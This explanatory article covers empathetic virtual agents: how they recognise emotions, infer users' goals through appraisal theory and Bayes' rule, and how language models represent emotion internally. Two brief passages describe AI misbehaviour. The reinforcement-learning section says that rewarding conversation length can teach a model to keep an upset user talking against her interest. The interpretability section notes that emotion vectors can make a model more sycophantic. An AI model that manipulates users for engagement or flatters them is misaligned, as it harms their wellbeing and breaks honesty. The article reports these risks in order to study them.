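# Empathetic virtual agents: how they infer users' emotions and goals, how they influence users, and the risks

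## What an empathetic virtual agent is

An empathetic virtual agent is a computer program that converses with a person as a distinct character, estimates how that person feels, and adapts its replies to the estimate. The word "empathetic" describes the program's behaviour and does not imply that it feels anything. Some virtual agents exist only as text in a chat window, while others have a voice or an animated face and body. Empathetic agents are part of affective computing, the study and building of systems that recognise, interpret or simulate emotion. Researchers built early examples as game partners and as characters in educational dramas. Most users today encounter them in general chatbots such as ChatGPT, or in companion apps such as Replika, which mainly offer an ongoing personal relationship with one character.

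### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a user writes to an agent that her job interview went badly and that she froze on the second question. The agent first has to recognise her emotion. Her wording suggests disappointment and perhaps embarrassment, and a microphone or camera would add tone of voice and facial expression. The agent's estimate can be wrong, since people often understate or hide what they feel.

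Next the agent has to infer what she wants. She may want comfort, advice for another interview on Thursday, or only somebody to tell, and her message fits all of these. According to appraisal theories in psychology, a person's emotion comes from their appraisal of an event, which is their evaluation of it against their own goals and expectations. A candidate who badly needed the job will be very disappointed, while one who applied for practice may not mind much. Disappointment is therefore a clue to a person's goals, and some agents infer the goal from the emotion.

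The agent then chooses a response, such as sympathising, asking what happened, or offering to rehearse the question she froze on. The reply will influence her mood and possibly her actions. She may calm down and prepare for Thursday, feel patronised, or decide to stop applying. The agent can see part of the effect in her next message. For example, a curt answer may indicate that she wanted advice and got only sympathy. The agent can then revise its user model, which is its running estimate of her emotions, goals, beliefs and traits. This process is a loop in which the agent recognises the user's emotion, infers her goals, chooses a response, influences her, and learns from the result.

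Agents also learn outside individual conversations. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next and writes replies by repeatedly making such predictions. Developers can adjust the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This process can make the model helpful or manipulative, depending on what developers reward. If they reward an improvement in the user's mood, the model may learn to comfort her. If they reward long conversations, it may learn to keep her talking about the interview when she would do better to go to bed.

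In many older agents, separate software handled each step, and an engineer could look up which emotion the program had assigned to the user. A language model usually takes in the message and produces the reply in one process, so any estimate of the user's feelings or goals leaves no readable record unless the developer has the model write it down.

### Understanding, sharing and concern

Psychologists have never agreed on one definition of empathy. In *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction*, Park and Whang (2022) observe that the number of definitions has grown with the number of researchers. Psychologists mostly disagree about how to combine three abilities that everyday speech doesn't distinguish. A friend with cognitive empathy can tell that the candidate is ashamed and knows why. A friend with affective empathy feels some of her shame himself. A friend with empathic concern wants her to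 be better off and acts to help her.

People can have one of these without the others. A counsellor may grasp a client's point of view without an emotional tie to the client. Sharing can even work against helping. Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017) note in *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* that another person's pain may distress an observer enough to make the observer withdraw. They adopt a broad definition from the psychologist Martin Hoffman, for whom empathy produces "feelings that are more congruent with another's situation than with his own situation". The two people's feelings need not be identical. If the interviewer was rude, a friend may feel anger while the candidate feels shame, and Hoffman would count the anger as empathy.

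Understanding is the easiest of these abilities to test in a program. Researchers can ask users what they felt and wanted, then compare the answers with the program's estimates. They can test concern by examining how the program behaves. Park and Whang imagine a robot that detects that a student looks tired, takes into account that it is exam week, and tells the student that sleep matters too. An evaluator can check whether this advice suits the student's situation and whether it helps the student, but not whether a caring motive produced it.

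There is no accepted test for whether an agent shares a user's emotion. Paiva and colleagues cite the neuroscientific view that empathy exists only if the observer is itself in an emotional state. Engineers can give a program a variable named "sadness" and raise it whenever the user seems sad, but the variable's value doesn't show whether the program feels anything.

Many experiments instead measure how empathetic the agent seems to its users. Park and Whang make that impression part of their definition, in which the purpose of a robot's empathic responses is "eliciting a positive perception of humans", by which they mean that people like and trust the robot and are willing to keep using it. An agent could score well on such ratings while misreading its users and advising them badly. Park and Whang knew of no measure of a robot's empathic capability itself when they wrote.

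### Showing empathy and evoking it

The candidate's agent shows empathy to her, while other agents are designed to make the user feel empathy for them. Both aims go back to VICTEC, an EU-funded project that ran from March 2002 to January 2005, according to Heriot-Watt University's *Projects*. Aylett (2016), in *Am I bovvered?*, credits VICTEC with pioneering the concept of an empathic agent. She says it aimed to create characters whose actions show empathy, or a lack of it, for other characters, and characters whose appearance, situation and behaviour trigger empathy in the user. Later researchers extended the first aim to agents that show empathy to the user.

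The software that came out of this work, FearNot!, dealt with bullying in schools. A child watched an animated episode in which one pupil bullied another. The victim then asked the child for advice, which could affect what the victim tried in the next episode. The designers wanted the child to care and to think about what helps, so they needed a believable victim with a visible emotional state and a situation the child could recognise. The program did not need to read the child's emotions. Paiva and colleagues describe a similar use in medical training, where young doctors practise interviewing a simulated patient with depression.

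A present-day companion character can both show empathy for users and invite them to feel empathy for it. For example, it may console a user about her interview on Monday and write on Tuesday that it missed her.

### From ELIZA to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the best-known ancestor of these agents, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and rearranged it into a reply, so a person who typed that she was unhappy might get back a question about being unhappy. ELIZA did not estimate anyone's emotions or goals. Even so, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Users can evidently attribute understanding to a program that has none, which is a reason to be cautious about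 ratings of how empathetic a program seems.

Rosalind Picard of MIT gave affective computing its name in a 1995 paper and a 1997 book. Systems in this field collect signals from cameras, microphones and skin sensors, and software learns to label those signals as a human observer would, for example as "confused" or "angry". The labels may not match what the person being measured feels.

Picard also worked on an early experiment on how an agent should respond when it knows a user is upset. In the study, published in 2002, Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Picard had people play a computer game that stalled on purpose. Some players then used a text program that asked about their frustration, acknowledged it and expressed sympathy. Others used a version that ignored their feelings or only let them vent. The players who received sympathy went on to play the game for longer than the others. The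 result impressed designers, but it is awkward that the game itself had caused the frustration.

Other studies of the period, collected by Paiva and colleagues, found that users saw empathic agents as more likeable, trustworthy and caring, and that such agents could reduce stress. In one exception, players found a competitive card game more stressful against Max, an animated agent that displayed empathic emotions, than against an agent that did not. People evidently respond differently to sympathy when it comes from an opponent rather than a helper.

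In 2017, Paiva and colleagues described two main ways to build an empathic agent, each with a serious drawback. Most researchers translated a psychological theory into rules. The theories were too vague for this, so programmers filled the gaps with their own decisions, and the program could differ greatly from the theory. Others recorded people in empathic encounters and trained a program on the recordings. This required many hours of data for each setting, and a program trained in one setting worked poorly in another.

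Language models changed this choice. They have learned from text on almost every subject, including job interviews, bereavements and quarrels with landlords, so developers no longer need a new set of recordings for each. The drawback is that the program contains no theory of emotion that anyone can check. The change was sudden. In February 2022, Park and Whang thought it was too early to say that commercial robots could empathise with people, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

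### How many people use chatbots for emotional purposes

Published figures for emotional use of chatbots range from 4% to about a third of the people surveyed, mostly because researchers ask different questions of different groups. The lower figures come from a broad sample of the American public. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One in ten of all adults use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The share using them for emotional support falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A separate Pew study found that 12% of American teenagers use them this way (Silberling,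 *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026).

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much larger number, classing 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users". The label covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, most commonly amusement. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with AI, and 20% had turned to it when lonely. That is about 9% and 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figures. Still, 36% of the group agreed that AI cares about their well-being.

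British figures look higher. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, in which 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, a category that seems to include companionship and social interaction as well as support. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) gives 31% for personal and emotional support, but as a share of people who already use language models regularly. In November, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) covered a study whose figures are also shares of AI users. Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help from it with their mental health, as had almost half of the users with severe psychological distress.

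Romantic use is less common overall, but it is not negligible among young adults. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that in a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to an AI romantic companion.

Dedicated companion apps account for only a small part of this activity. Among Americans who count as AI companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service for conversation with invented characters. Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that only 1% used Character.AI more than any other chatbot. A product's intended purpose also doesn't reliably show how people use it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) reports a survey of 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviews with 30. Some confided in ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as an assistant, and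 some used Replika, a companion app, for help with writing.

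## Recognising the user's emotion

Besides the user's words, an agent may have access to the pitch, loudness and pace of her voice, her facial movements, and readings from wearable sensors. These sensors can record her heartbeat, her brain's electrical activity, and how well her skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for estimating the user's emotion from these signals.

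### From signals to labels and scores

Many systems output a label from a fixed list. A common list contains the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman linked to characteristic expressions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Developers often add "neutral". Other systems output scores for valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to activated. The candidate's panic the night before her interview and her disappointment afterwards would both have low valence, but arousal would be high for the panic and fairly low for the disappointment. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so some systems separate them with a score for dominance, meaning how much control the person feels. Labels are easier to act on, but scores can describe mild or mixed states that have no name on the list.

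Older systems either pooled the measurements from every channel and made a single decision, or made a separate decision for each channel and then merged the decisions. Suppose the candidate says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. A text classifier might put 70% on neutral and 30% on sad, and a voice classifier 20% on neutral and 80% on sad. Averaging these gives 45% neutral and 55% sad, so the system labels her "sad". The average loses a useful clue, the mismatch between her words and her voice.

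Language models that accept sound and images can take in such a mismatch directly. A separate network, the encoder, converts the recording or picture into lists of numbers, and an adapter puts these into the form the language model uses for words. The model processes everything together with an instruction, such as "name the speaker's main emotion", and writes an answer. With a different instruction, the same model can give a valence score or explain its conclusion. However, the explanation may be plausible without describing how the model reached its label, and Wu and colleagues count the difficulty of seeing how models get from evidence to judgement among the field's main unsolved problems.

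### How accurate recognition is

For most of the datasets that Wu and colleagues list, a program's accuracy measures only how well it agrees with outside annotators, who looked at or listened to a clip and labelled the emotion they perceived. Many of the clips show actors, and one widely used collection, MELD, consists of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. Only a few of the datasets use labels from the people who had the emotion. These are mostly small laboratory studies with physiological sensors, such as one in which 32 participants rated their own reactions to music videos.

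Annotators also disagree with one another, and researchers often discard the disputed cases. FI, a collection of photographs from social media, includes only the 25.9% of candidate images that passed a majority vote. Tests on such data are easier than real conversations, where an agent must also respond to users whose emotions are ambiguous.

Emotions are hard to recognise in natural speech, even when ambiguous clips are removed. In a 2025 competition, teams had to assign one of eight emotions to short podcast clips. According to *MATER* (2025), the test set had 3,200 clips, balanced across the eight emotions, and the task left out clips on which annotators disagreed. The organisers scored entries by macro-F1, which is the average of F1 = 2PR / (P + R) over the eight emotions. For sadness, for example, P is the share of the clips a system calls "sad" that have that label, and R is the share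 of the sad clips that it finds. Random guessing would give about 12.5%, and the baseline system scored 32.9%. *ABHINAYA* (2025) came fourth with 41.8%, which its developers raised to 44.0% after the deadline.

Measured accuracy on text depends heavily on how finely a test divides emotions. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on paragraph-long scenarios, each involving one of 135 emotions. The model named the exact emotion 15.2% of the time. When the researchers sorted the 135 words into six broad groups, it chose the right group 87.1% of the time, so most of its errors confused emotions within the same group. Such errors can still matter for an agent, because a user who feels ashamed needs a different reply from one who is only disappointed, even though both emotions might count as sadness.

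These tests use finished recordings or invented scenarios. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition during live conversation, with the users' own reports as the standard. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a small humanoid robot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers told the robot to evoke a particular emotion without naming it. The target emotion varied in the first conversation, where surprise and disgust were the most common, and was always happiness in the second. A camera system classified each user's facial expressions, GPT-4 analysed what the user had said, and the user then reported what they had felt.

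The face system was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing, even though the researchers counted only cases in which the user reported an emotion the system could output. It detected disgust or anger in 25 of the 40 conversations, while users mostly reported happiness, calmness or attention. The researchers describe a "poker face" effect, in which people concentrating on a machine frown or keep still, and the software classifies this as hostility.

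Text analysis was 45% accurate, on a longer list of emotions. It identified happiness in 12 of 14 cases but missed attention in seven of eight and calmness in seven of nine, perhaps because people rarely say that they are calm. It also confused the emotion in a story with the emotion of the person telling it. One user recalled having been scared but finding the episode a little funny once it had ended well, and the system tended to classify such users as feeling bad now. A program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 35%, so the 45% is less impressive than it looks. The sample is small, and newer models may well do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Although the system was wrong more often than right, users gave the agent 3.6 out of 5 for understanding their emotions after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second.

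### How a language model represents emotion

Researchers can study how a language model labels an emotion by examining its internal computations as well as its answer. The model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through successive layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations. A concept can correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and a vector describes that direction.

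Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion, making 1,200 stories per emotion. The researchers fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is then

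v(e) = m(e) − m,

where m(e) is the average activation over the stories about e, and m is the average across all the emotions. Subtracting m removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being stories. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation that they found in emotionally neutral text. To see how strongly a new passage involves an emotion, they measured how far its activations point along that emotion's vector.

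The vectors responded to suitable passages in large collections of ordinary documents and to messages that implied an emotion without naming it, including one from a user who keeps imagining how tomorrow's job interview could go wrong. The vectors' arrangement resembles human ratings of emotions. Their main axis of variation correlates at 0.81 with ratings of valence, and the next at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this resemblance surprising, since simpler statistics of word use might show the same pattern.

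To test whether the vectors merely detect emotional vocabulary, the researchers wrote a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and they changed only the number of milligrams. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activation of the "afraid" vector, measured just before the model began its reply, rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell. Because the wording stayed the same, the model must have combined the number with what it had learned about the drug.

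In another version of the test, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user sounded cheerful in both cases. The activation reflected the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood. This can be an advantage for an agent, because a reply that matched the user's good mood could be fatal.

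In a conversation, the model also has to keep the user's emotions apart from those of the character it plays. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the human's and the assistant's emotions were chosen independently, and from each party's turns they extracted vectors for both parties' emotions. They found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, pointing in almost unrelated directions, for the emotion of the other speaker. The model represents a user's sadness with the first set while it processes her message and with the second while it writes its reply. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and the same two sets appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Strengthening or weakening the vectors also changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it more or less sycophantic.

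The researchers then looked for a record of a character's emotion that would be present at every token, even when the emotion was irrelevant to the current words. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases where the character hid the emotion and 39% of cases where the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, and they found no persistent record of a character's emotional state.

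The model can do without a lasting record of someone's emotion because a mechanism called attention lets it draw on any earlier part of the conversation when it becomes relevant. In a text about two people with different emotions, a later reference to one of them reactivated the model's representation of that person's emotion and not the other's. The model therefore seems to look up the emotion when needed, while many older agents stored the user's current mood in a variable. Sofroniew and colleagues do not rule out that a lasting record exists in a form their method could not detect.

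*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) seems at first to contradict this result. Zhang and Zhong trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Qwen3 and LLaMA models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models processed about 400,000 Reddit-style messages, each categorised as neutral or as one of Ekman's six emotions. The probes could still identify the emotion of a user's message hundreds of tokens into the model's reply, and anger and fear remained detectable longest.

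The two findings can both be right. Zhang and Zhong point out that a model tends to answer an angry message in a calming tone throughout its reply. A probe might detect the anger from that tone even if the model stores no record of it. Zhang and Zhong also tested their probes on messages from their own collection, whereas the Anthropic classifier failed only when researchers tried it on other kinds of text.

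When the researchers asked the smallest Qwen3 model to name the emotion, it was right 51% of the time, but a probe on its activations reached 72%. In the 8-billion-parameter version the gap had almost closed, at 79% and 81%. Small models evidently encode emotional information that does not appear in their answers. In the two models that the researchers examined layer by layer, the emotional signal was strongest halfway through one and three quarters of the way through the other. The accuracy figures measure agreement with labels from another language model, Qwen3-32B. Those labels can be odd, and in one of the paper's examples a message of delighted praise is labelled "sadness".

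### Whether expressions reveal emotions

Improving a classifier won't enable it to recognise an emotion from a face that doesn't show it. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) argued that much of the field wrongly assumes that each emotion has a characteristic facial expression from which an observer can diagnose it. For a scowl to diagnose anger, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry and only when they are angry, across different situations and cultures.

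The evidence is weakest on the first point. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in only about 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% for individual emotions. These rates are above chance for most emotions, but a system that relies on scowls to detect anger will miss most of it. Few studies report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion, but people do scowl when they concentrate, as the users with poker faces apparently did. They can also deliberately make the crinkled-eye smile that researchers long took as a sign of real happiness.

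Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measure that reliably identifies any one emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it rises in other emotions too. Researchers therefore have to rely on the judgement of participants, observers or themselves, and the accuracy they report is agreement between judgements. Self-report is also limited because some people can't put their feelings into words.

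Supporters of basic emotion theory, which holds that emotions such as anger and fear each have a typical expression, reply that people vary around that expression and often suppress it for social reasons. Large recent studies give them some support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* draws on 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This shows that faces carry more information about emotion than a list of six emotions can capture, though not that one face is enough to tell what a person feels. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* cites a later meta-analysis that still found a modest to low match between expressions and self-reported emotion. Part of the dispute comes from the kind of faces researchers study. Dawel, Krumhuber and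 Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, point out that most experiments use posed expressions, which can reveal how viewers respond to a face but not whether they have read a real feeling correctly.

Context helps a good deal in interpreting facial expressions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise produced even moderately consistent expressions, and viewers judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. A conversational agent often has this context because the user has just described the situation. If the candidate has said that she froze on the second question, her frown has fewer likely meanings. Such context probably explains much of the advantage that text had over facial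 expressions in the experiment by Dragut and colleagues.

What people write doesn't always show what they feel. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked writers to label the emotions in their own texts, then had other people and language models label the same texts. Both often failed to match the writers' labels, though the models almost always did better than the human annotators. The objection of Barrett and colleagues therefore applies to text in a weaker form. A language model may recognise emotion better than a stranger does, but a user who writes "I'm fine" may give no sign in the text of how they feel. Unlike a camera in a shop, though, an agent can ask.

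### Errors across cultures and groups

The same expression can mean different things in different places. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* describes a study in which tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated facial expressions and said what the expressions meant to them. The researchers identified 28 dimensions of expression, whose meanings were 63% preserved across the countries. A system trained in one country would therefore only partly transfer to another, and its developers might not notice the errors if they tested it only in the first. The study didn't measure how often people in each country make these expressions when they feel the corresponding emotions.

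For language models, there is less evidence on whether accuracy differs between demographic groups. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* tested how well Llama 3.1 identified emotions while playing people of different races, genders, ages, religions and incomes. The model was less accurate when it played members of underrepresented groups, and its mistakes varied with the persona. They mostly resembled the mistakes of real people from the same groups, with gender among the exceptions. This suggests that the model has absorbed assumptions about how different people interpret emotions. The test is weak evidence of how well a model recognises the emotions of real users from those groups, because it didn't have the model identify such users' emotions. That question matters most in settings such as work and school, where EU law already restricts emotion recognition.

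Human readers have a related bias. Li and colleagues found that annotators labelled a text more accurately when they were demographically similar to its writer, so a dataset annotated mostly by one group will tend to have less accurate labels for other people's texts. Telling language models the writer's demographics improved their accuracy only marginally, so an agent would gain little accuracy by collecting such details about its users.

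## Inferring the user's goals

After an agent correctly labels a user's emotion, it must still infer her goals, and the emotion is a clue to them. For example, if a company postpones her job interview by a week, relief suggests that she wanted more time to prepare, while alarm suggests that she needs the income soon.

### From appraisal to emotion and back

*Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* (Gratch and de Melo, 2019) lists the evaluations of an event on which appraisal theories of emotion tend to agree. People assess whether the event is new, whether it helps or harms their goals, how certain it is, who or what caused it, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits social norms. They do some of this unconsciously.

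Joy follows an event that helps a person's goals, and sadness follows one that harms them. Anger requires that somebody else caused the harm and that the person has some power to deal with it. Guilt requires that the person caused the harm by breaking a norm. Hope and fear arise while the outcome is still uncertain. An agent can therefore infer more than the user's goal from an emotion. If the candidate is angry about her interview, she probably blames the interviewer and may want to complain. If she feels guilty, she probably blames herself, perhaps for not preparing, and may prefer help with practice.

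Reverse appraisal means reasoning backwards along this chain. An observer who knows what happened and sees a person's emotional reaction can infer how that person appraised the event, and from that what they wanted. The inference depends on the event. A smile from a game partner after both players have cooperated suggests that the partner values cooperation, while the same smile after the partner has cheated suggests the opposite. Gratch and de Melo describe experiments in which people drew these opposite conclusions from the same expressions and cooperated accordingly.

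Gratch and de Melo point out that people might reason this way even if appraisal theory is wrong about how emotions arise, because they may be applying a folk theory of emotion. An agent that learned to reason backwards by copying people would also copy their mistakes.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the inference an exact form:

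P(goal | emotion, event) ∝ P(emotion | goal, event) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the probability that the user has a certain goal, given her emotion and the event. It is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would react to the event with that emotion, multiplied by the prior, which is the probability of the goal before she reacted. This version assumes that the event alone gives no evidence about the goal, which is reasonable if the agent caused the event by showing her something.

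Suppose an agent shows a user a cheap, slow flight. It considers two possible goals, a cheap journey and a fast one, and initially treats them as equally likely. If she wants a cheap journey, there is a 0.2 probability that the flight will annoy her, since even a bargain hunter may dislike a long layover. If she wants a fast one, the probability is 0.7. She is annoyed, so

P(fast | annoyed) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.78.

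In practice, the agent has only its recogniser's estimate of her emotion. Suppose the recogniser is right 80% of the time, whether or not she is annoyed. If she wants a fast journey, the probability that it classifies her as annoyed is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, where the second product covers false alarms. If she wants a cheap one, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. When it classifies her as annoyed, the probability that she wants a fast journey therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.32), or about 0.66. If the recogniser were right only half the time, the agent would learn nothing from its estimate, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

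The agent's inference also depends on its prior. If four in five of its customers want the cheapest fare, "fast" starts with a probability of 0.2. Even if the agent is certain that the user is annoyed, that probability rises only to 0.47, so "cheap" remains the better guess.

The calculation can also fail because the right goal is missing from the list. Suppose the agent next shows the user a fast, expensive flight, for which the two probabilities of annoyance are reversed, and she is annoyed again. With perfect recognition and equal priors, the two reactions cancel out and each goal's probability returns to 0.5. A human travel agent would suspect she wants a flight that is both cheap and fast, or cares about something else, such as the airline. The program can't infer such goals unless its developer put them on the list.

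### Models tested against human judgement

De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2012) described an early program of this kind in *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision-Making*. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. They asked 405 people to imagine playing against an animated character and told them how the first round had ended. Participants watched a video of the character's reaction, rated how the character seemed to appraise the result, and judged how likely it was to cooperate next.

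The researchers trained three models on 940 of these judgements. One used only the result of the round, another added the character's expression, and the third also included appraisals, such as whom the character seemed to blame. In the model with expressions but no appraisals, the probability that a joyful character seemed likely to cooperate was 72% after mutual cooperation and 18% after the character had exploited the participant.

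Knowing the expression raised accuracy from 62.4% to 69.9%. A program that always predicted defection would score 62.4%, so the expression helped, but only modestly. Adding the appraisals did not increase accuracy further, but it did help when a separate group of 202 people read statements such as "I do NOT like this outcome and I blame YOU for it" instead of seeing a face. On those data the appraisal model was 66.7% accurate and the others 57.5%. This is encouraging for agents that work through text, because users often state their appraisals outright. For example, a user who writes that the recruiter never bothered to call back is saying both what went wrong and who is to blame.

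Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, extended the approach to games of 20 rounds, using data from 711 people. Their model infers how much a player cares about the other player's earnings, which it represents as an angle θ:

U = cos θ × (own payoff) + sin θ × (other's payoff)

Here U is the value of a result to the player. At 0° only the player's own payoff counts, and at 45° both payoffs count equally. After every round, the model updates the probability of each angle from the player's choice and facial expression. The inferred angles correlated moderately (0.36) with participants' ratings of the player's reputation, and the model's predictions of cooperation correlated moderately (0.42) with what participants expected.

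The model was also easy to mislead because it assumes that expressions honestly reflect appraisals. When a player used an exploitative strategy but showed joy at mutual cooperation and regret after cheating, the model inferred a more generous character. An agent that makes the same assumption will misjudge a user who hides her annoyance or pretends to like a suggestion.

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied how to predict emotions from goals. An agent needs such predictions, written P(emotion | goal, event), to infer goals from emotions with Bayes' rule. They used "Split or Steal", a game from a British television show in which two players secretly decide whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither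 gets anything.

The model first infers from a player's choice what that player probably wanted and expected. Besides money, a player may want to avoid ending up with less than the other player, to avoid taking more than a fair share, and to look good to the audience. The model then computes appraisals by comparing the result with what the player wanted, what they expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it converts the appraisals into predicted strengths of 20 emotions, using a formula fitted to the predictions of 554 people. For example, a player who split and lost the whole pot probably trusted the other player, so the model predicts more envy than for a player who stole and also won nothing. It predicts more regret for the player who stole.

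Houlihan and colleagues compared the model's emotion predictions with those of another 1,512 people, who saw a photograph of each player and a short description, such as "Software engineer at Google". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.854. It scored 0.762 when the researchers removed the stage that infers motives from choices, and 0.663 when they removed every motive except money.

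They also tested whether the model could predict how people's expectations for a particular player would differ from their expectations for a typical one. The full model scored 0.439, and the two reduced versions scored 0.089 and 0.116. The reduced versions had evidently succeeded on the first test mostly by capturing how players in general react. An empathetic agent can likewise predict the average user's feelings well while predicting almost nothing about how the user it is talking to differs from that average.

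None of these studies checked the inferences against anyone's true goals or feelings. The animated characters had none, and Houlihan and colleagues compared their model only with observers' predictions. Observers are an imperfect standard. An earlier study of the same game show, reported in *A computational framework for emotion understanding* (Houlihan, 2022), found that the emotions people saw in players' expressions did not distinguish one outcome of the game from another. People also made systematic errors when they inferred the event from the expression.

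### Language models and users' choices

All these models required researchers to specify the possible goals. A language model needs no such list, but it may not revise its guesses as Bayes' rule requires. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) introduced a flight-booking task in which a program updates its estimate of a user's preferences after each request. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version to test language models in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The language model tries to recommend the flight the user will choose, and is then told which one she chose. Inferring preferences from these choices follows the same logic as inferring goals from emotions.

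In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly to the 624 possible sets of preferences reached 81% accuracy by the last round. The language models, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, did much worse, and most barely improved after the first round. Neither telling them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. Van Steenkiste and Linzen say that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everybody wants the cheapest option. In the flight example, such a model has a prior so strong that the user's behaviour hardly affects the model's conclusions.

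Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. This worked better than training them on the right answers, probably because it taught them to stay uncertain in early rounds, when there was too little evidence to tell what the user wanted. The training also improved the models' recommendations for hotels and online shopping, which they had not been trained on.

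*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what this training changes inside a model. The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. The version trained to imitate the Bayesian program agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time. The version trained on right answers agreed 69% of the time, and the untrained version was close to the 33% expected by chance. The researchers also probed the models' activations and found that the version trained on right answers contained more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected.

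A bad recommendation therefore doesn't prove that a model has failed to work out what the user wants. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that calculating the best flight from a model's ratings of the user's preferences generally gave better recommendations than asking the model for one directly. Developers might get better results by having an agent write down its user model before it replies. The models in both studies are old, though, and current ones may make better use of what they infer about the user without this step.

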